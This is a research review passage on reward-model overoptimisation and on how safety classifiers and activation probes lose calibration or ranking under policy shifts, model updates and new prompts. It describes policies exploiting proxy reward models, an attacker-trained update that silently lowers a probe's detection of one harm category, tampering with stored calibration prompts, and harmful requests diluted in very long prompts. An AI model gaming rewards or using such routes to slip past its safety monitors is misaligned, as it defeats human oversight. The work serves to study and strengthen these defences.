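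None of the reward-model studies reviewed here shows a change of policy degrading a model's ranking while its average score stayed accurate. The closest case is a language-model judge tested by Lin and colleagues, whose ranking failed before its average score did. Examples of good ranking with scores that are too high or too low are easier to find. However, few studies could have detected a loss of ranking with an accurate average, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it is rare.

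### When average score and average quality diverge

Human judgements at every stage of a training run would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large *gold* reward model in place of people. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against a proxy, and scored the resulting answers with both models. The proxy's average score kept rising, while the gold average rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold average closely followed

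$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, a measure of how far apart they are. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gold average peaks at $d = a/2b$. In reinforcement learning the curve had a similar shape, with $\log d$ replacing the $d$ inside the brackets.

These curves compare averages and do not directly measure how often the proxy orders two answers correctly. In an idealised case they still contain some information about order. Suppose training produces the ideal policy in Lamparth and colleagues' formula, with the proxy's score as $R$ and $t = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $t$ means a weaker penalty. If $G$ is the gold score, then for any one prompt

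$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dt} = \text{Var}(R), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[G]}{dt} = \text{Cov}(R,G).$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $\text{Cov}(R,G)/\text{Var}(R)$, the change in the gold average per unit increase in the proxy average. This ratio is also the calibration slope among the current policy's answers to that prompt. If the gold average falls while the proxy average rises, the slope is negative, and answers with higher proxy scores tend to have lower gold scores.

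Even then, most pairs could be in the right order, because a few terrible answers with very high scores can make the slope negative. In real training, an update that makes one good answer more likely can also make similar bad answers more likely, so the gold average can fall even if the proxy ranks the current answers well. Counting correctly ordered pairs would show whether it does. With a gold model, this requires no new human labels, since both models can score every answer.

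*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives an example with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 under this reward model but fell from 803 to 502 under a gold judge. The two scales are separate, so only the changes are informative. If both are ordinary Elo scales, the reward model would pick the later policy's answer over the earlier one's about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would pick the earlier policy's answer about 85% of the time.

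So the reward model ranked two versions of the policy in the wrong order by the gold judge's standard, though it may still have ranked answers from a single version well. The paper does not treat the fall in the gold judge's rating as proof that people would find the answers worse.

### Translated, scrambled and restyled answers

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured ranking and calibration separately. They used an open OpenAssistant reward model and a set of English posts, each with two summaries and a human preference between them. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and checked whether the model still scored the preferred summary higher. For calibration, they compared the model's accuracy with its confidence, meaning the Bradley-Terry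 probability that the summary it scored higher is the preferred one.

| Posts | Summaries | Pairs ranked correctly | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries damaged both ranking and calibration. Translating only the posts cost two points of accuracy, yet calibration improved.

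The difference comes from how much the reward model's confidence fell. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 87% on the English text. With translated summaries, average confidence would have been 86%, barely lower, although accuracy had dropped by almost seven points. With translated posts, it would have been 81%, a larger drop than the drop in accuracy. Because the model had been overconfident on the English text, this brought its confidence closer to its accuracy, so ECE fell even though ranking became slightly worse.

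LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the text by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. With light scrambling of the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and calibration got worse. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell sharply too, and ECE ended up lower than on the intact text. Heavy scrambling came closest in the study to removing ranking ability while preserving calibration. Low confidence means the model gave the two summaries similar scores, as a calibrated scorer would if it could not rank them.

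Heavily scrambled text is an unconvincing example of a failing reward model, though. LeVine and colleagues warn that the original human preference may no longer hold for such text. If neither summary makes sense, there is no correct ranking, and the model should give them similar scores. They also don't claim that random word changes represent any real shift. The translated text gave results similar to those for light scrambling, with around 15% of words changed.

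Scrambling the posts had much less effect. Even with completely random posts, accuracy and confidence fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected, so the reward model seems to have judged the summaries largely without using the posts. A policy shift changes the responses, the part of the input to which this reward model was more sensitive.

The same study tested an alarm that needs no labels. For two responses with rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$, the *energy score* is

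$$E = -\log\big(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\big),$$

which is high when both rewards are low. Its AUROC for telling translated summaries from English ones was 0.73. A threshold that caught 95% of the translated summaries would also have flagged 71% of the English ones. Adding a constant to both rewards changes the energy score by the same amount, so the alarm depends on the absolute level that Bradley-Terry training leaves open. It can indicate that the text is unfamiliar, but not whether the reward model still ranks it correctly.

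All of these results come from one reward model, small by current standards, and one collection of summaries. A change of style is closer to what training does to a policy, and several newer reward models have results on a test of it. The benchmark RM-Bench has easy, normal and hard levels, and the hard level checks whether a reward model still prefers the correct response when style or length favours the wrong one. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, report the share of pairs that each of these reward models ordered correctly:

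| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma, 27B | 94.3% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4% | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| WildReward, 8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model orders 94% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, but does worse than guessing on the hard level of RM-Bench. Its ranking clearly worsens when the responses change, as expected when a shortcut stops working on new outputs. The comparison does not cover calibration at RM-Bench's three levels, so we cannot tell whether an average would have revealed the problem. The hard pairs are also difficult by design, and a real policy's answers would probably include fewer of them.

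Peng and colleagues trained their own reward model, WildReward, on users' reactions in real conversations instead of on preference pairs. It ranks last of the four models on RewardBench but first on the hard level. They suggest that the training data helped because users complain about long answers that are wrong.

### Refitting the reward model to the new policy

Ackermann and colleagues give a formal reason why a reward model should get worse as the policy moves. Suppose the settings $\theta_{\text{old}}$ give the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers from the original policy, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ give the lowest loss on pairs from the current one. By definition,

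$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{new}}).$$

More comparisons from the original policy bring the reward model closer to $\theta_{\text{old}}$, which is the wrong target after the first update. The estimate is *inconsistent*, meaning it does not approach the right value even with unlimited data. Unlimited reinforcement learning does not help either, because the policy optimises the wrong reward.

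The argument applies to misspecified reward models, which surely include all real ones, but the inequality does not give the size of the gap. The inequality is also about the loss, which depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. A reward model with a higher loss on the new pairs might therefore only be miscalibrated, without ranking them any worse.

The remedy is *importance weighting*. The developer keeps the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that the new policy would be likely to produce. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the weight is

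$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

This requires no new labels, because people's preference between two given answers does not depend on which policy generated them. In theory, a reward model trained with these weights approaches $\theta_{\text{new}}$ as the number of comparisons grows.

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem, in which the policy chooses a point in a square and the true reward is a bumpy function of that point. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, which was too small to match the function. At intervals, they drew pairs of points from the current policy and checked whether the reward model ordered them correctly. Its accuracy was high at first but fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then began to drop.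 Retraining with importance weights made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and the third policy trained this way came close to the optimum.

This experiment measures how well the reward model ranks the policy's own outputs throughout training, and that ability is lost. It does not measure calibration, and the deliberately tiny reward model makes the effect much easier to produce than in a large language model.

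The language-model experiments used a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold model. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary training and 73.6% of the time with two rounds of reward model retraining. The gains were smaller on a chatbot task, from 21.3% to 24.5% for the same policy and from 66.1% to 69.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

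It is unclear how much of this improvement came from better ranking. Ackermann and colleagues did not report the reward model's accuracy in these runs, although the gold model could have supplied the labels. Their method also changes the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its latest version after each round, instead of the original one, so the policy can move further. In single runs on the summarisation task, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two.

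The weights were also very mild. Small differences multiply over long texts, so if the new policy makes every token 10% more likely, a pair of 50-token answers gets a weight of about 14,000, and a few such pairs would dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore limited the weights and raised them to the power 0.001. Even a pair that the new policy is a million times less likely to write then has a weight of about 0.99, so the retrained reward model must have learned from almost the same data as the original. It may have helped partly because its errors differed from those the policy had already learned to exploit, but the researchers did not test this.

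### Calibration and accuracy across reward models

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined whether reward models that rank well are also well calibrated. They took Bradley-Terry reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Most prompts in that benchmark have four answers, only one of which is right. They converted the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and calculated ECE over all the answers.

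Better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate, with a strong but imperfect correlation. It was strongest for prompts about safety and for a category that tests whether an answer stays on topic, and weakest for maths and for precise instructions, such as a required format. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers about safety or staying on topic can be partly right, so a model's confidence can rise gradually with their quality. In maths, one small slip makes the whole answer wrong.

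Part of the correlation may be automatic, because an overconfident reward model's calibration error grows with the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. If several such models are about equally confident, the most accurate will have the lowest calibration error, even if it is no better at estimating its own uncertainty. The correlation also applies to reward models as published, and recalibrating them would change it.

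With the four-answer format, comparing the average probability with the average label is also useless as a calibration check, as it is in Motwani and colleagues' method. The four probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one answer is right, so both averages are always 0.25.

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with ArmoRM on the normal level of RM-Bench. After Platt scaling on half of the data, WildReward had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.8% on the other half, and ArmoRM had 8.8%. The gap between WildReward's scores for the two responses in a pair helped predict whether it ranked them correctly. On the half of the pairs with the largest gaps, it was right 87% of the time.

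Ordinary preference benchmarks don't test ranking across prompts. In a test that did, using 948 responses from real conversations, WildReward was better than several Bradley-Terry reward models at separating responses users liked from those they disliked. This is expected, since WildReward learned from ratings on a common scale. But the test favoured WildReward, because the same automatic procedure labelled both the test responses and WildReward's training data.

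Both studies used fixed sets of answers, so they show how ranking and calibration differ between reward models but not how they change for a single reward model when the policy changes.

### Ranking and calibration during training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* is the only one of these studies to report both ranking ability and calibration on answers that a language model wrote while training on the scores. It comes from FuturixAI, which built the scorer. The scorer, which FuturixAI calls a decision model, is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an extra output layer. Given a maths problem and an answer, it outputs the probability that the answer is correct. The study compares it with a *softmax judge*, which uses the same underlying language model and the same question but reads the probability from the model's ordinary next-token prediction. Neither scorer sees the correct answer.

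On a fixed benchmark, the paper compared both with a Skywork reward model trained on preference pairs. The Skywork scores were far from probabilities at first. Passed through the function $\sigma$, they predicted that 90% of the answers were right, when 47% were. The paper then used 100 labelled answers to calibrate each scorer:

| Scorer | ECE after calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 0.058 | 0.81 |
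| Softmax judge | 0.059 | 0.71 |
| Skywork reward model | 0.073 | 0.71 |

The decision model and the softmax judge have almost the same calibration error, but one ranks much better than the other.

For the training runs, the developers calibrated both scorers on 1,024 answers from four other language models and then kept the scorers fixed. They trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem. Each run produced 25,600 answers, all labelled using an answer key.

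| Measured on the policy's own answers | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Mean score minus share correct, over the run | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Only right answer among eight gets the top score | 59.3% | 52.3% |

The decision model ranked well, and its average score stayed too low by a small, steady amount, so it shows neither failure. The softmax judge ranked almost as well by AUROC, but its calibration error was nearly twice as large. Each scorer graded the policy it was training, so the two columns describe different answers to the same problems.

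This AUROC is pooled across problems, and fewer than one in a thousand of its pairs compare two answers to the same problem, as GRPO does. In groups with a single right answer, the decision model gave the top score to a wrong answer about 41% of the time. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to ordering about 87% of pairs correctly, which is far better than guessing but clearly below the pooled 0.956.

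The paper also gives one AUROC for the whole run and tracks only the average error from step to step, so it could have missed a gradual loss of ranking ability. The policy did not change very much. Its accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and its answers became about a quarter longer. A longer run, or a switch to a different model, would be a harder test.

A second experiment used only the 1,758 problems on which the untrained policy got at most three of eight answers right. Ranking remained good, with an AUROC of 0.89, but calibration failed. The average score was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct, and ECE was 0.11. The lower AUROC may reflect only the absence of easy problems.

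The change in the share of correct answers can explain much of the calibration error. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct, and the standard correction for a fall to 17% turns a score of 0.5 into 0.27. On the full set of problems, the policy was right much more than 36% of the time, and the scores were too low. Both errors are in the direction expected from label shift. The paper recommends recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

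Calibration also varied by subject. Code that the decision model scored above 0.9 was right only 74% of the time, compared with 87% for maths. The paper attributes the gap to missing information, since a model that reads code without running it can overlook an error that a hidden test would catch.

A wrong level can affect training even if the order is right. *SWE-RM* (2025), which concerns reward models for programming agents, argues that calibration errors distort the updates. If $c$ is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, the error at score $r$ is

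$$b(r) = r - \mathbb{E}[c \mid r],$$

and the training update contains an extra term proportional to it. In GRPO, though, only differences in $b(r)$ between answers in the same group matter, because they stretch or shrink the gaps between rewards.

The gap between rewards for right and wrong answers shrank in this way in the run on hard problems. The reward included partial credit for the steps before the first mistake, and it averaged 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, where an answer key would give 1 and 0. The version of GRPO in this study does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the smaller gap directly made the updates smaller.

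## What has been measured in safety classifiers and activation probes

Three kinds of change can make a safety classifier less reliable. Users may send new kinds of prompts, the policy model may produce new kinds of output, or developers may update a model whose activations a probe uses, so that the same text produces different activations. A new release can bring all three changes, but most experiments isolate one.

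### Keeping a probe and its threshold through a model update

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested 16 updates to public language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Some updates turned a base model into a chat model, and others replaced one release or training stage with the next. For each update, they trained a linear probe to recognise harmful prompts from the older model's activations and set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They ran the same test prompts through both versions without changing the probe or the threshold. They repeated two of the tests on a second data set, for a total of 18 comparisons.

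A threshold counted as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows some of the results.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
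| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training stage | 1.1 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts. In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

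Raising all the scores can do this, because it moves harmless prompts past the threshold without changing AUROC. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by 0.27 standard deviations doubles the rate to 2%, and a rise of 1.3 standard deviations brings it to about 15%. Looser thresholds are a little less sensitive. At a 5% target, the scores must rise by 0.36 standard deviations to double the rate, and Shire and Kim found damage in six of the 18 comparisons instead of 11.

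Real updates also changed the spread of the scores. In 90.5% of 63 comparisons covering nine of the updates, the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. The change in the mean alone did so in 73%. Most updates therefore seem to have shifted and stretched the scores without rearranging them much.

In all ten comparisons where false alarms increased, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, because the scores of harmful prompts had risen too. But when Shire and Kim reset the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of harmless prompts on the new Mistral chat model, it caught only 35.1% of the harmful ones, down from 39.6% before the update. On the second data set it caught 62.6%, down from 71.3%. This update had worsened the ranking among the highest scores, which barely affects full AUROC.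 After the other base-model updates, the detection rate with a reset threshold stayed close to its old level or rose.

The change from v0.1 to v0.2 of Mistral's chat model was more dangerous because the probe caught half as many harmful prompts and false alarms almost disappeared, so users would have had less reason to complain. This is the only such case in the study, and the release also changed the model's configuration.

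Shire and Kim compared alarms that a developer might use after an update. One goes off if AUROC falls by 0.05 or drops below 0.70. Another estimates the new false-positive rate from harmless prompts that the developer has kept. If those prompts' scores had mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, the estimated ratio of new to old false-positive rates at threshold $\tau$ is

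$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((\tau-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((\tau-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

The alarm goes off if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In 156 comparisons using probes at many layers of the models, the AUROC alarm caught 1.9% of the damaged thresholds. The alarm based on the estimated rate caught 91.8% and correctly stayed off for 89.8% of the undamaged ones. Counting how many of the stored prompts scored above the threshold worked about as well.

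This comparison favours the rate check, because the study defines damage as a change in the false-positive rate. The result shows that a developer can't use AUROC to check a threshold, but AUROC can still be a good measure of ranking. The rate check uses only harmless prompts, so it would miss a fall in the scores of harmful prompts if the scores of harmless prompts stayed the same.

Shire and Kim deliberately produced this kind of failure. Acting as an attacker who controls the update, they trained the model so that the probe gave lower scores to one category of harmful prompt. For one of the three categories they tried, three of the five training runs cut detection by at least 10 percentage points, even after a threshold reset, and neither alarm went off. The probe had become worse at ranking that category above harmless prompts, but its overall AUROC and false-positive rate looked normal.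 Checking detection on a small labelled set of harmful prompts from each category would have caught all three runs, though they designed this check after seeing the attack.

If only the threshold has failed, it can be reset without new labels. Resetting it on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target. However, the stored prompts have to be safe from tampering. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate allows ten of the 1,000 prompts to score above it. If an attacker replaces ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, those ten fill the allowance, and the threshold ends up above every harmless prompt. With this attack, detection fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%.

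A threshold that still works for typical prompts after a model update can also fail for borderline ones. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by a factor of 1.17, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set designed to reveal exaggerated caution.

The content of the training data also matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and on safety data. The error in the false-positive rate, measured on a log scale, was more than five times as large with the safety data. In both cases it was largest after 25 training steps, so even a short update can cause this error. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful.

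It is hard to tell from these figures how often thresholds fail in practice. Eight of the nine comparisons that started from a base model showed damage, compared with three of the nine in a second group, which were mostly updates to chat models. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the difference. Reading the activations at a different position in the prompt changed whether three comparisons in the second group showed damage.

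Other studies, such as *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, have found larger losses of ranking ability. Among Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models, the median fall in AUROC was about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. They could not explain the difference because the models, data and amount of training all differed. However, they also cite a concurrent study of two other model families in which rankings survived but a 5% threshold drifted.

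### Random noise in the embeddings

The most complete loss of ranking ability comes from a simulation by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained toxicity classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Their data were 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. To simulate an update to the language model, they added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments and rescaled each embedding to its original length. They then ran the unchanged classifiers on the result.

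AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted class, so scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as 90% confidence. The classifier was wrong with more than 80% confidence on 38.4% of the test comments.

Noise $\varepsilon$ adds a term $w \cdot \varepsilon$ to a linear classifier's raw score, where $w$ is the classifier's weight vector. If this term is large, it often determines the score's sign, and so which class the classifier picks. Confidence stays high because the term doesn't pull the score towards zero, where confidence is lowest.

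Sahoo and colleagues call these silent failures because a developer who monitored only average confidence would see little wrong. But the classifier was badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 73% and an accuracy of 52%. ECE can't be smaller than that 21-point gap. In one of the paper's analyses, ECE rose from 6.1% to 26.9%, and in another it rose from 1.2% to 22.6%. Anyone with labels for the new embeddings could have found the failure by comparing average confidence with accuracy.

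The average harm score might have been more misleading than the average confidence. Half of the comments were toxic, so if the noise raised about as many scores as it lowered, the average score could have stayed near 0.5 and matched the share of toxic comments, even though the classifier did no better than chance. The classifier would then have lost its ranking ability while its mean calibration stayed intact. The paper's main results concern confidence, so they do not show whether this happened.

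The noise was also much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of size 0.02 as turning an embedding by about 1 degree, but in their formula 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. With 896 coordinates, the noise has a length of about $0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$. The embedding has a length of 1, so the noise turns it by about 31 degrees. The experiment therefore shows what large changes to the embeddings do, and it is weak evidence that a small update would do the same.

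In that paper, adding the same vector to every embedding also reduced AUROC to about 0.5, which is hard to explain. Apart from the effect of rescaling, a shared shift should have preserved the ranking, as the real updates in Shire and Kim's study mostly did.

### Jailbreak-style prompts in Polish

Changes in another model's activations don't affect a classifier that reads text, but the classifier still has to work on new kinds of text. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a Polish safety classifier from the IT company Billennium that scores each text separately for five kinds of harm. Most of its training texts were statements, but they tested it on 520 prompts written mainly as jailbreak-style commands, such as "Devise a strategy". The table gives results for an early version, including the average score of texts that actually belonged to each category.

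| Category | Prompts in the category | AUROC on the new prompts | Average score, validation data | Average score, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 31 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sexual content | 18 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Crime | 505 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

For self-harm and sexual content, the classifier still ranked the prompts well, but its scores had fallen so far that a threshold of 0.5 would miss most of these prompts. F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score with 1 as the best value, averaged 0.90 over the five categories on validation data and 0.18 on the new prompts with the same threshold. Choosing the best threshold for each category on the new prompts themselves raised the average to 0.60.

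Górski and colleagues diagnose a failure of "calibration rather than discrimination", except for crime. The classifier's F1 for crime was 0.965 on validation data, which would be impossible with an AUROC much below 0.9. Its AUROC for crime on a set of 520 prompts was 0.72, so its ranking got worse too. The size of the drop is uncertain because only 15 of those prompts were not about crime. AUROC was 0.86 for hate and 0.49 for vulgar language, but the vulgar category had only four prompts.

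Recalibrating with Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the old validation data raised F1 only from 0.18 to 0.22, because the relationship between scores and correct labels was different for the new prompts.

For a later version of the classifier, the researchers fitted a temperature and a threshold for each category on 172 of the new prompts, and F1 on the other 348 was 0.70. But the new prompts included no safe text, so the fitting procedure did not penalize false alarms. It set the crime threshold at 0.025, and the classifier then flagged every safe text as crime. When the researchers refitted the settings on a more balanced set, the classifier flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but F1 on the full set of jailbreak-style prompts fell to 0.50.

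This trade-off suggests that the problem goes beyond calibration. An AUROC measured on the 520 prompts compares crime prompts only with other prompts from the same collection. A deployed filter also has to score crime prompts above ordinary safe text, which the benchmark doesn't test. If harmful commands and ordinary safe texts get similar scores, no threshold can separate them, however well the classifier ranks the commands among themselves.

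The researchers addressed the cause more directly by adding 340 artificial crime prompts in the jailbreak style to the training data. The average score of the crime prompts then rose from 0.19 towards 0.55.

### Scoring a guardrail's decisions

Some companies promise that nobody will read their customers' prompts, which makes it hard to check whether a safety filter works. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested a way to address this at Microsoft. They trained a second model, the scorer, to estimate the probability that a filter's decision on a prompt was correct. This score does not directly measure how harmful the prompt is. They used three open safety filters and 13 data sets, and tested the scorers on each data set after training them on the other 12.

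The best combination was a fine-tuned Phi-4 model judging the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard. It had an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.206, so its probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Assuming that every decision was correct would have given an ECE of 0.307. Across all 15 combinations of scorer and filter, AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. The lowest value is only slightly better than chance, although Faulkner and colleagues call these values high. The figures come from unfamiliar data sets, so they show moderate ranking and poor calibration, but not how much either had changed.

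Differences between the data sets probably explain part of the calibration error. A filter may classify nearly every prompt correctly in an easy data set and misclassify half of those in a hard one. A scorer trained on twelve data sets has little information about how hard the thirteenth is, even if it can identify doubtful decisions within it.

The ranking was still useful. For the best combination, decisions in the top fifth of scores were correct about 37 percentage points more often than those in the bottom fifth. If a company accepted only the highest-scoring decisions and allowed at most 10% of them to be wrong, it could accept between 24% and 36% of all decisions, depending on the filter. However, Faulkner and colleagues used labels to find these cut-offs. With unlabelled customer data, a company could not rely on a score of 0.9 to mean 10% errors. They therefore recommend using the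 scores to choose which decisions to recheck, not to estimate the filter's accuracy.

### Leaving out whole data sets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows a clearer loss of ranking ability. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, combined 18 data sets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or other material that an AI agent reads. He trained probes on the activations of four language models. When the test prompts came from the same data sets as the training prompts, AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999. When he left out one data set at a time and tested on it, the combined AUROC was between 0.829 and 0.920.

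Most of the data sets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe could often classify a prompt just by detecting which data set it came from. A separate classifier identified a prompt's data set from the activations 89% of the time.

Part of the fall in AUROC may still come from differences in score level between probes, because the combined figure pools scores from many separately trained probes, one for each data set left out. But for a similar probe that used a different encoding of the activations, Fomin also reports an average AUROC within the data sets that contain both kinds of prompt. Differences between probes can't affect this average, and it was only 0.867, so the ranking itself was far from perfect.

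Thresholds also transferred badly. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in one data set and 17.4% of those in a collection of company emails. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in one data set and 42.8% in another. The best threshold varied widely between data sets.

Some of these figures can't be used to tell poor ranking from poor calibration. In one data set of attacks on AI agents, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the prompts and the one for Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. The data set contains no harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether the Qwen probe ranked the attacks below harmless prompts or ranked them correctly but gave them scores just below 0.5.

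Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training data. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the directions in the activations that best identified the data set made detection worse overall, which suggests that the probes use some of the same information to recognise data sets and attacks.

### Requests hidden in very long prompts

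Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyberattack requests on prompts much longer than the training prompts. They put harmful requests of fewer than 10,000 tokens into collections of code to make prompts of up to about a million tokens. They set each probe's threshold using short prompts.

The researchers report errors at that threshold rather than AUROC, but the two error rates set a limit on how bad the ranking can be. Whenever a harmful prompt is above the threshold and a harmless one is below it, the scorer has ordered that pair correctly. Therefore

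$$\text{AUROC} \ge \text{TPR} \times (1-\text{FPR}).$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published error rates.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | AUROC is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| Attention, a weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Same attention training, but using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.56 |
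| Highest average over any ten tokens in a row | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.96 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.98 |

The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. These rates do not show whether it ranked long attacks poorly or merely gave all long prompts low scores. Averaging across the prompt makes both plausible, because a harmful request that takes up 1% of a prompt has little effect on the average, and differences in the other 99% could outweigh it.

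Taking the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution but raises the scores of harmless long prompts, because a prompt with a million tokens has more chances to contain a high-scoring one by accident. A probe that takes the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens did well on both kinds of error. Kramár and colleagues trained it without long prompts; including them meant that training the attention probe took 22 times the resources.

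The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 9% of short ones, and flagged 11% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. By the same reasoning, its AUROC on those conversations is between 0.65 and 0.97. The upper limit is below 1 because some pairs must be in the wrong order, with the harmful conversation scoring below the threshold and the harmless one above it. The range is too wide to show whether the errors come from poor ranking or a badly placed threshold.

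### Which failure is more common

In these studies, wrong score levels and badly placed thresholds are more common than a loss of ranking ability. No study shows a classifier losing its ranking ability while staying calibrated.

The evidence that thresholds can fail while ranking holds is strongest for updates to a model whose activations a probe reads. Shire and Kim found 11 damaged thresholds and no large fall in AUROC. Their AUROC criterion requires a somewhat larger change than their threshold criterion. If scores are normally distributed, a shift of 0.27 standard deviations doubles a 1% false-positive rate, while the gap between harmful and harmless prompts has to shrink by about 0.4 standard deviations for AUROC to fall from 0.92 to 0.87. The observed shifts were as large as 1.3 standard deviations, and the gap hardly changed. This pattern is not universal, because fine-tuning did damage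 probes' ranking in some studies.

When users' prompts change, ranking and thresholds often get worse together. Prompts from a new source can remove a shortcut the classifier relied on, as in Fomin's experiments, whereas a model update leaves the text unchanged. How much ranking ability remains seems to depend on how closely the new prompts resemble the old ones and on which harmless texts the test includes.

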